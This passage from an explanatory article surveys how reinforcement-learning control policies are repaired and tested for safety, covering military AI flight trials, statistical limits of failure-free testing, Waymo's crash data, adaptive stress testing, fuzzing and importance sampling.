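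To get examples of safe play, the program uses a form of fuzzing. It makes random changes to the successful route and combines the results, keeping versions that finish the level. The developers then retrain the existing network on examples from near the places where the policy died in testing. They mix these with the policy's own recent experience, gradually raising the examples' share from zero to a half so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly. After another 5,000 training episodes, they test again. If the policy still fails anywhere, they repeat the repair, covering both the old and new places where it failed.

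Tappler and colleagues compared two rounds of repair with 15,000 extra episodes of ordinary training, starting from the same policy and running each approach five times. On the third level, ordinary training did not make the policy safer. The first repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the policy still scored badly because it kept dying at a point that no test covered. The team added examples from that point, and after the second repair the score rose while test failures stayed low.

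At the fourth level, the first repair fixed most of the failures it targeted but caused others elsewhere, and the policy became less safe overall. The second repair fixed most of the remaining problems, although one test still failed in three of the five runs. Further ordinary training could also make this policy less safe, even though the reward function penalised deaths.

In a separate maze with lava, the proportion of failed tests fell from 16 per cent to 0.62 per cent after repair, according to the text. But the chart's scale stops at 3 per cent, so the 16 may be a misprint for 1.6. If so, the improvement would be less than threefold, not about 26-fold.

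Games suit this method because a program can return to any moment and try again thousands of times. Engineers can do the same in a flight simulator, but the examples they produce will be safe in the air only if the simulator is accurate. The method also needs a safe way out from the point of failure. If the aircraft is already too low to recover, the developers have to find an earlier decision to correct.

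Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, choose new training situations before the policy has clearly failed in them. They use sampled episodes to estimate which situations are safe by a strict standard and which are safe only by a more lenient one. A second phase of training then starts from the situations that are safe only by the lenient standard. They report that this reduces uncertainty about the policy's safety more than adding random disturbances does.

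### The X-62A

Military programmes have tested parts of this cycle in flight. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under the control of experimental software and imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, two American programmes used it for 12 test flights in just over two weeks. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran Autonomous Air Combat Operations, which practised long-range combat against a simulated opponent. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran Air Combat Evolution, which practised dogfighting.

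An official from the long-range programme, whom AFRL did not name, said the team could fly an agent, update it using flight data and fly the new version within hours. An agent here is the software that makes the decisions, including any learned policy. The official also stressed the need to fly agents after simulator training to check how the simulator differed from live flight.

This is the closest any public statement about the X-62A comes to describing a retraining cycle based on real flights. But "update" could mean a complete training run, brief extra training or an adjustment to one setting. The official didn't say how often the team had made such updates or what tests a new version had to pass first.

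The official attributed the quick turnaround largely to the aircraft's safety trip system, an automatic cut-out. Engineers can fly a new agent after a few hours' work if a separate system will stop it from doing anything disastrous. Without that protection, they would need to know much more about the agent before take-off.

Air Combat Evolution later staged dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official Air Force account, reports that the programme made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* places those flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The 21 probably include some of the 12 flights in December, so adding the two totals would count those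 flights twice.

We can learn very little about retraining, including the number of cycles, from the 100,000 lines. Developers retrain a neural network by changing the numbers stored inside it, which they can do without editing any code. Engineers can also rewrite thousands of lines that connect an agent to the aircraft's controls without retraining anything.

The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, but does not say whether they did on other flights or whether the automatic system ever intervened. The Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop which side won.

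According to a Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop, the team developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions and staying within the aircraft's limits, "in advance of formal verification methods". Without counts of how often agents broke these requirements before and after the agents were updated, outsiders cannot tell how well the changes worked.

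### Flight trials in 2026

As Search pointed out, the policies that flew mock combat in the modified F-16 received their opponent's position and movement directly. More recent trials have addressed this weakness. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that an agent flying the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. It carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing.

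Lockheed Martin, which built the agent and wrote the announcement, calls the intercepts successful but doesn't report how many the team attempted or how many versions of the agent flew. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, a policy that fails about one time in ten could have produced the same record by chance.

Another programme, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), has converted standard F-16s so that an agent can fly them. According to DARPA (2026), the conversion does not change the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents and eventually to fly them together. Its announcement gives no flight or failure counts. Programme manager James Valpiani says that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI.

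The Swedish manufacturer Saab has tested an agent on its Gripen E, an operational fighter. It completed three flights with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, starting on 28 May 2025 (Saab, 2025). Centaur flew manoeuvres for long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a second, crewed Gripen acted as the opponent, and a safety pilot in the first was ready to take over.

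The Week's *Saab's Gripen E fighter jet lets AI to take full control* (2025) reports that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, and sometimes cut off data from the command network. These are sensible ways to look for weaknesses, but three flights could test very few combinations. Saab and Helsing planned to analyse the flight data afterwards.

Helsing says it trained Centaur by reinforcement learning for more than 500,000 flight hours, according to GovCon Exec. That would be 57 years of continuous flying, so nearly all of it must have been in simulation. The official accounts of the American trials mention only AI or machine learning, so Centaur is the clearest example here of a reinforcement-learning policy in a fighter.

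Saab has since flown its own agents. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, from November 2026, describes training over millions of simulated hours, followed by long-range combat trials on the Gripen E. Saab says it has validated this ability in real flight, but the article does not report the number of flights, the results or any retraining cycles. It attributes the agents to "various AI techniques", which may or may not include reinforcement learning.

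According to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, Peter Nilsson, who heads the work at Saab, has said that an hour-long simulated exercise can generate as much data as a billion hours of human flying. Such totals measure how much an agent has practised, but a large total doesn't mean the gap between simulation and real flight has closed.

Nearly everything the public knows about these trials comes from the organisations that ran them, which have good reason to publicise successes. The announcements show that learned agents can control fighters during carefully supervised tests, but readers can't tell from them how often an agent would cause an accident without a safety pilot, or how many rounds of retraining it took to reach an acceptable standard.

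Saab nevertheless expects that its technology could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Nilsson considers the flights easier than turning them into a reliable capability that keeps learning and improving, which would also mean testing a series of new versions.

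## How much failure-free testing would show that a policy is safe enough?

Even 27 intercepts without a failure would be weak evidence of safety. A short calculation shows how many failure-free intercepts are needed to rule out a given failure probability.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode, and no episode affects another. Its chance of getting through n episodes without a failure is

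$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Testers who want 95 per cent confidence choose n so that a policy with failure probability p would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. That happens when np is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 episodes | About 3,000 episodes |
| 1 in 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile) | About 300 million miles |
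| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) | About 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years |

A short failure-free test proves very little by this standard. Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone flew 20 episodes in calm air without a failure, which rules out only failure probabilities above about 14 per cent.

In this test, 95 per cent confidence means that a policy with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the policy is safe. If a team tested 1,000 policies and only ten were safe, about 50 unsafe ones could pass, along with at most ten safe ones.

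Policies that are safe enough often fail the test. A policy that fails half as often as the limit p allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/p episodes without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 per cent chance. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but they then need about 4.7/p episodes for the same confidence.

### Why aviation asks for one in a billion

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for large aircraft from past accident rates. At the time, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all the systems together one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among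 them.

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour looks less extreme across a whole fleet. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, a fault with that probability would destroy one aircraft about every 33 years. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would destroy 30 a year.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing to such a target would take. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system met its target would take three times as long, with no failures.

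Software can be given a failure probability even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli argue that its faults are there from the start, but when an input triggers one depends on the outside world. The same is true of a frozen policy, whose network stays the same while the traffic and weather around it vary.

Engineers can't count on avoiding the long test by combining several less reliable programs, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. If three programs vote on each output, each is wrong once in a million inputs, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson, in an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from policies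 trained with different random seeds in the same simulator, since they would all learn the simulator's mistakes.

Testing whether programs fail independently has the same problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century-long test would probably show no joint failure.

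Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing. If the observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that it will survive another x hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99 per cent chance of running for another ten hours without failure, but only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other evidence, including good engineering practice, helps, but not enough to validate ultra-high dependability in complex software.

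Testing can show that software meets less demanding targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports that 4.61 million successful tests are enough to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than one in a million per test. His team's automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. But targets for software that runs continuously, which includes most control policies, are usually set per hour, and the same calculation then requires 4.61 million hours of failure-free testing. A policy that acts only in emergencies is easier to test, because testers can count emergencies instead of hours.

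### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars. They used 2013 rates for American drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
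| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

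Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take so long because testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. Waiting for that many deaths may be acceptable when monitoring cars already in service, but nobody could justify it as a test before release. The death rate for human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, also changes during a long test. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

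Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving alone. The distances needed are much more manageable for injuries and crashes than for deaths, particularly if the cars are far better than human drivers.

Developers also record disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, and these happen often enough to show a trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a falling rate as proof that the cars are getting safer. As the software improves, the safety driver may trust it more, pay less attention, and fail to take over when needed. A company judged on disengagements also has a reason to reduce them whether or not its cars become safer.

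### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the episodes are independent, the policy stays the same, and the tests match the operating conditions. If any of these assumptions is false, an unsafe policy can easily pass.

Suppose a drone flies 3,000 test episodes over ten days. It copes with ordinary weather, but one day in 50 brings wind in which it crashes on 5 per cent of flights. Its overall failure probability is one in 1,000, so by the rule it should have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. But there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten days will be windy, in which case it passes. Flights on the same day share the same weather, so the 3,000 flights sample only ten days of weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such clustering by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability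 that one failure is immediately followed by another.

Combining test results from different versions of a policy can also mislead testers. Suppose developers test ten successive versions for 300 episodes each and see no failures. They might claim 3,000 clean episodes and a failure probability below one in 1,000. But they will release only the last version, and its 300 episodes support a limit of one in 100. If the final round of training introduced a regression that causes failure in one episode in 200, the new version would still have a 22 per cent chance of completing its 300 episodes without failing. How much the earlier tests should count depends on the retraining.

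Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that testers might reasonably combine miles driven before and after a policy change if a simple, unchanging backup system prevents most accidents. The overall failure probability may then stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a changed policy can get into different kinds of dangerous situations, and the backup may handle some of them less well.

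Tests that don't match the operating conditions can miss a danger completely. One of Aziz and Wei's networks looked perfect in quiet airspace but had a problem with crowded airspace, which a million more quiet episodes would not have revealed. Even a smaller mismatch can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy fails in 20 per cent of crowded episodes, and crowding occurs in 1 per cent of real episodes but only 0.1 per cent of tests. Its real failure probability is one in 500, yet it has a 55 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, which would suggest a probability below one in 1,000.

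A fast simulator can supply billions of hours, but if the simulation gap conceals a fault, extra simulated hours won't expose it.

Testers also have to notice every failure. Ashmore points out that running millions of tests requires an automatic way to check each result. Collisions are easy to detect, but subtler failures, such as the close passes by Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone, can go uncounted if nobody writes a check for them.

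### What if there is good evidence before testing starts?

The rule of three uses only the test record. Strigini (2025) objected to Kalra and Paddock's calculation for this reason in a mailing-list discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety, so the useful question is how much the test driving adds to that confidence.

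Bayesian inference can answer this question. Before the test, assessors state how probable they think each possible failure probability is, then update those beliefs with the results. But they rarely know enough to assign a probability to every possibility. When a test produces no failures, the probabilities they made up to fill the gaps can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessors for much less. They need only say, for example, that they are 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is no higher than some very low goal. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that are consistent with this statement. After n episodes without a failure, confidence that the failure probability is no higher than a limit p is at least

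$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

Here ε is the goal and θ is the confidence before testing that the policy has met it. The pessimistic assumption is that any policy that misses the goal is only just worse than p, because such a policy is the hardest to detect by testing.

Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 episodes, the goal is one in 100,000, and the assessors are 90 per cent confident that the policy meets the goal. Out of 1,000 policies with equally good evidence, 900 would meet the goal, and suppose the other 100 have failure rates just above the limit. After 755 episodes each, about 893 of the 900 and 47 of the 100 would have had no failures. A policy with no failures is therefore 95 per cent likely to meet the goal (893 out of 940). This test takes about a quarter of the 3,000 episodes that the rule of three requires.

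The same calculation requires about 5,200 episodes if the assessors start with only 10 per cent confidence, and none if they start with 95 per cent, because they then already have the confidence the test was meant to provide. The method can therefore greatly reduce testing, but the reduction is valid only if the initial confidence is justified.

A single failure can eliminate the advantage. Suppose the assessors believe that no policy of this kind could fail less than once in 10 million episodes. If the policy in which they had 90 per cent initial confidence fails once, they need about 10,000 episodes in total to reach 95 per cent confidence again. The method assumes that a good policy would almost never fail, so even one failure strongly suggests that the policy is bad.

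Zhao and colleagues used the method to calculate how many miles driverless cars would need to travel without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The answer was 69 million miles with 90 per cent initial confidence that the cars were already 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million falls between the two.

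Requiring 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement before any public road testing is demanding. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what fraction later proved free of safety faults. That works better for a simple backup that brings the car to a stop than for a large neural network, since engineers can verify the backup by conventional methods. Few learned policies have a long service history, so much of the initial confidence would have to come from the backup. The method also can't justify a limit stricter than the goal, however long the test runs.

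Strigini accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the largest real-world record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) had reported up to the end of March. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

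| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

When the cities are combined, the mileage is enough to detect a difference from human drivers in all three outcomes. From the figures, there were about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between three and eight or nine, but not between three and 58.

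Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet the rule of three. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles. The national rate isn't a fair benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways, motorcycles and large trucks.

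The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85 per cent. Waymo has since raised its estimate of the reduction in serious crashes to 95 per cent, based on the larger record.

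Waymo produces these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. It also adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

Most of the analysis pools the miles from every software version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. The totals therefore show how the service has performed over time, but a newly retrained version could be better or worse. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release a version, and later uses the road record to check that process.

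Waymo's safety data cover its complete service, including the sensors, the software and the remote staff who help the cars in uncertain situations. The data do not include how Waymo trained the driving software, or how much of that training, if any, was reinforcement learning. Nobody can therefore use them to calculate the failure probability of a reinforcement-learning policy on its own.

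## How do testers find and count rare failures?

Nearly all of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles were uneventful. In a simulator, testers can skip most such miles by creating the situations most likely to cause a failure.

Deliberately difficult tests give developers the examples of failure they need to repair a policy. However, a policy will fail more often in these tests than in service, so the results can mislead anyone who needs its failure probability to decide whether to release it. Testers therefore have to treat finding failures and estimating how often they occur as separate tasks.

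### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any policy will fail if the tester makes the situation hostile enough. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve across the road when no driver would have time to avoid it. Developers learn little from such crashes, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the most likely way a system can fail.

They use reinforcement learning to do the searching. A second learning program controls the environment, and at each step it chooses disturbances such as wind or the movements of other traffic. The system under test responds, and the simulator works out what happens next. Over a whole episode, the searching program scores

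$$G = B + \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T$$

Here p_t is the real-world probability of the disturbance at step t, and B is a bonus if the system fails. If it doesn't fail, B is a penalty based on how close it came to failing, measured for example by the smallest distance between two aircraft. The program can therefore make progress by turning wide misses into narrow ones before it has found any failure.

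Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure gets the best score. Suppose a drone will crash after three gusts in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, or after one gust with a 1 in a million chance. The three gusts together have a 1 in 1,000 chance and add −6.9 to the score, while the single gust adds −13.8. The program therefore favours the three gusts.

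Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They drew 100 encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of American air traffic and let the program vary how the pilots flew. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. Other near collisions happened only if a pilot flew against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do.

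The 18 per cent is not a failure probability, because the search was looking for a collision in every encounter. In nearly 6 million ordinary simulated encounters from the same traffic model, another version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The versions differ, but most of the thousandfold difference in rates must come from the search.

The search found no collisions in the other 82 encounters, but Lee and colleagues could not tell whether collisions were impossible there or the program had missed them. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, develops a different search method and accepts that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation.

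Adaptive stress testing can be used on neural networks because it does not depend on how the system works inside. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to output how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure has occurred. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to driving and reports that a neural network trained to search for failures found more probable ones, and did so more efficiently, than the older tree search technique.

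Lee and colleagues also describe a version for comparing two systems. It searches directly for regressions by running both systems at once and rewarding disturbances that make the new one fail while the old one stays safe.

### Fuzzing and falsification

Most fuzzers search more simply, by changing test situations at random and building on the changes that seem most promising. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three simulated tasks, allowing 12 hours for each run.

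The hardest task was city driving in a simulator called CARLA, where each test set the car's route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Every method tested the same driving policy. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Tests run | Crashes found | Share of tests that crashed | Groups of similar crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
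| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

The crash rate ranged from 3.8 to 15.2 per cent although the policy never changed. Only random testing comes close to measuring a failure probability, and only for the mix of situations that the simulator generates. "Crash" here also includes a car failing to reach its destination within 200 steps. Zolfagharian calls this kind of poor performance a reward fault, and uses "functional fault" only for a policy that enters an unsafe state.

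A long list of crashes may come from only a few problems. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into two groups, while G-Model's 188 fell into about ten. The fuzzers' crashes also started from almost entirely different situations. A team that used only one fuzzer and fixed everything it found could still miss many faults that another would have revealed.

Kang and colleagues excluded impossible situations by counting a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same test. This rule makes sense for comparing fuzzers but would be risky in a safety assessment, because it also discards any situation in which both policies fail, which could hide faults they share.

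The policies in this comparison failed in 1.1 to 7.2 per cent of random tests, so their failures were not rare. On the two simpler tasks, random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers. Random testing would be much less practical for rare failures. Each random driving test took about 18 seconds, so the 300,000 failure-free tests needed to rule out a failure probability of one in 100,000 would take about 63 days. Kang and colleagues did not test whether any fuzzer would do better with failures that rare.

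Falsification is a broader term for searching for a counterexample to a safety claim. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines falsification with a model checker, a program that examines every route through a simplified map of the policy's behaviour. The method builds this map by grouping similar states from recorded episodes. The search starts from the states with the highest estimated risk and alters them to create situations that the recordings hardly cover.

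The model checker found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a navigation task. In a third task, simulated insulin dosing, an existing fuzzer found the most, 100.

Le and colleagues counted a violation whenever a learned risk score crossed a threshold, whether or not the policy went on to hit a wall, so the policies did not necessarily fail in 94 or 86 per cent of those episodes. In the insulin task, the violations their search found lay much further from the recorded data than the fuzzer's. The researchers treat this as an advantage because it reveals unfamiliar dangers, but a state far from every recording may also be one that no patient would ever be in.

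The paper's results show that a clean report from a model checker can be misleading. With a backup policy that took over in risky states, the checker found no violations in the maze or the navigation task, but the search still found 63 and 57, respectively. The paper's proof that the combined method is unlikely to miss a violation assumes that every unsafe episode either appears on the map or begins in a state already marked as high-risk, which is much of what testers are trying to find out.

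### Counting staged failures with importance sampling

Testers can calculate a failure probability from staged tests if they know how often each situation occurs in service. The method, called importance sampling, gives less weight to situations that are tested more often than they occur in service.

Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, a vehicle pulls out suddenly in front of a car, and the car's driving policy crashes in half of these cases. The true failure rate is 5 in 100,000 trips. Testers who ran 200 ordinary trips would have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a crash, so they make a vehicle pull out on 100 of the 200 trips and see about 50 crashes.

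The hazard was present in half the tests but occurs on only one real trip in 10,000, so the testers made it 5,000 times too common. To correct for this, they count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by 200 tests gives 0.00005, which is the true rate of 5 in 100,000. By chance, the number of crashes would usually vary between about 40 and 60, which would put the estimate between 4 and 6 in 100,000. The testers would need about 2 million ordinary trips to get an equally precise estimate.

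The general formula is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here n is the number of tests, x_i is the situation in test i, p(x_i) is its probability in service and q(x_i) is its probability in the tests. The value of c_i is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the formula gives the true failure probability, as long as the tests have some chance of including every situation in which the policy could fail.

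Now suppose that low sun also blinds the car's camera on one trip in 5,000, and the policy always crashes when it does. The true failure probability is then 25 in 100,000, but the testers haven't thought to stage low sun. There is a 98 per cent chance that the camera won't be blinded in any of the 100 tests without a vehicle pulling out. If it isn't, they will still report about 5 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. Staging the vehicle pulling out more often will only make them more confident in this wrong estimate.

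If low sun does occur in one of those 100 tests, the estimate will be far too high. Trips without a vehicle pulling out make up almost all real driving but only half of the tests, so each crash on one of them counts as about two. A single such crash would raise the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is 40 times the true rate. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the low and high estimates would average out to the right answer over thousands of repetitions. But testers who use it once will probably get an estimate that is much too low.

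### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Testers can't stage a hazard they haven't identified, and a good policy fails too rarely for ordinary testing to reveal its weak points. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for those weak points in earlier versions of the same policy.

A policy fails much more often early in training than later. The DeepMind team recorded each training episode's starting situation, how far training had progressed and whether the policy failed. They then trained a separate neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from any starting situation. The episodes were already part of training, so the team didn't need to run extra ones to collect the records.

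They tried this on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of a track. To find a failure, their program drew 10,000 random poses for the humanoid, or 1,000 random tracks for the car, and ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure probability, they used the predictions to decide how often to test each situation, then weighted the results by importance sampling.

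| Task | Ordinary testing | With the failure predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the car's failure probability | 11,000 | 750 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians for five policies. The time saved was smaller because the predictor also has to be trained. For the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took 6 minutes, whereas ordinary testing would have taken about 77 hours.

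The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of thousands, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the probability of failure by a factor of only 34. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to include every kind of situation in which the policy fails, or it will be too low.

The estimates were also rough. Uesato and colleagues required them to be within a factor of three of the true value 95 per cent of the time. For a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes, an estimate between one in 330,000 and one in 37,000 would meet this standard.

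Testing only the most dangerous situations would not give the most efficient estimate. Uesato and colleagues prove that testers should choose situations in proportion to

$$p(x)\,\sqrt{f(x)}$$

where p(x) is how often a situation occurs in service and f(x) is the policy's chance of failing in it. If a drone crashes on 1 per cent of windy flights and 0.01 per cent of calm ones, testers should make windy flights ten times more common relative to calm ones, even though they are a hundred times more dangerous.

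The predictor can also help developers choose which version of a policy to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. In ordinary testing, 36 never failed and so could not be ranked against each other. The team used the predictor to pick a version more than three times as reliable as the typical choice from ordinary testing. The version from the end of training was not the most reliable.

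The method depends on the final policy failing in similar ways to its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is not enough otherwise. Suppose that late in training, the humanoid learns a faster way to regain its balance, which makes it fall half the time from certain poses that earlier versions handled well. The predictor might estimate the risk in those poses at only 1 in 10,000. Under the square-root rule, the program would then accept such a pose for testing 1 per cent of the time. If it accepted the average pose 10 per cent of the time, it would test the dangerous poses ten times less often than ordinary testing would.

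Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, and using the ordinary result if the ordinary tests produce several failures. At worst, this takes twice as long as ordinary testing alone. It protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but ordinary tests are unlikely to catch a new kind of failure that is very rare.

The team could check its estimates only because these policies failed often enough for ordinary testing to establish the true rates. That testing took about 20 million humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes. Nobody could do this for a policy that should fail no more than once in a billion hours. The 3/p rule would require 3 billion hours of testing, and even a 34-fold saving would leave about 88 million.

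### Training the surrounding traffic

The humanoid's starting pose largely determines how hard its task will be. On the road, danger often develops later, when another driver brakes or cuts in. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the surrounding vehicles to create that danger. The car under test can use any driving software, because the reinforcement learning is applied to the traffic around it.

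Most moments in normal driving have no bearing on whether a crash follows, so an ordinary learning algorithm would struggle to learn which hostile manoeuvres the background vehicles should make. Feng and colleagues remove the irrelevant moments from the training data and join the remaining ones together, so that the vehicles learn from a dense series of dangerous moments.

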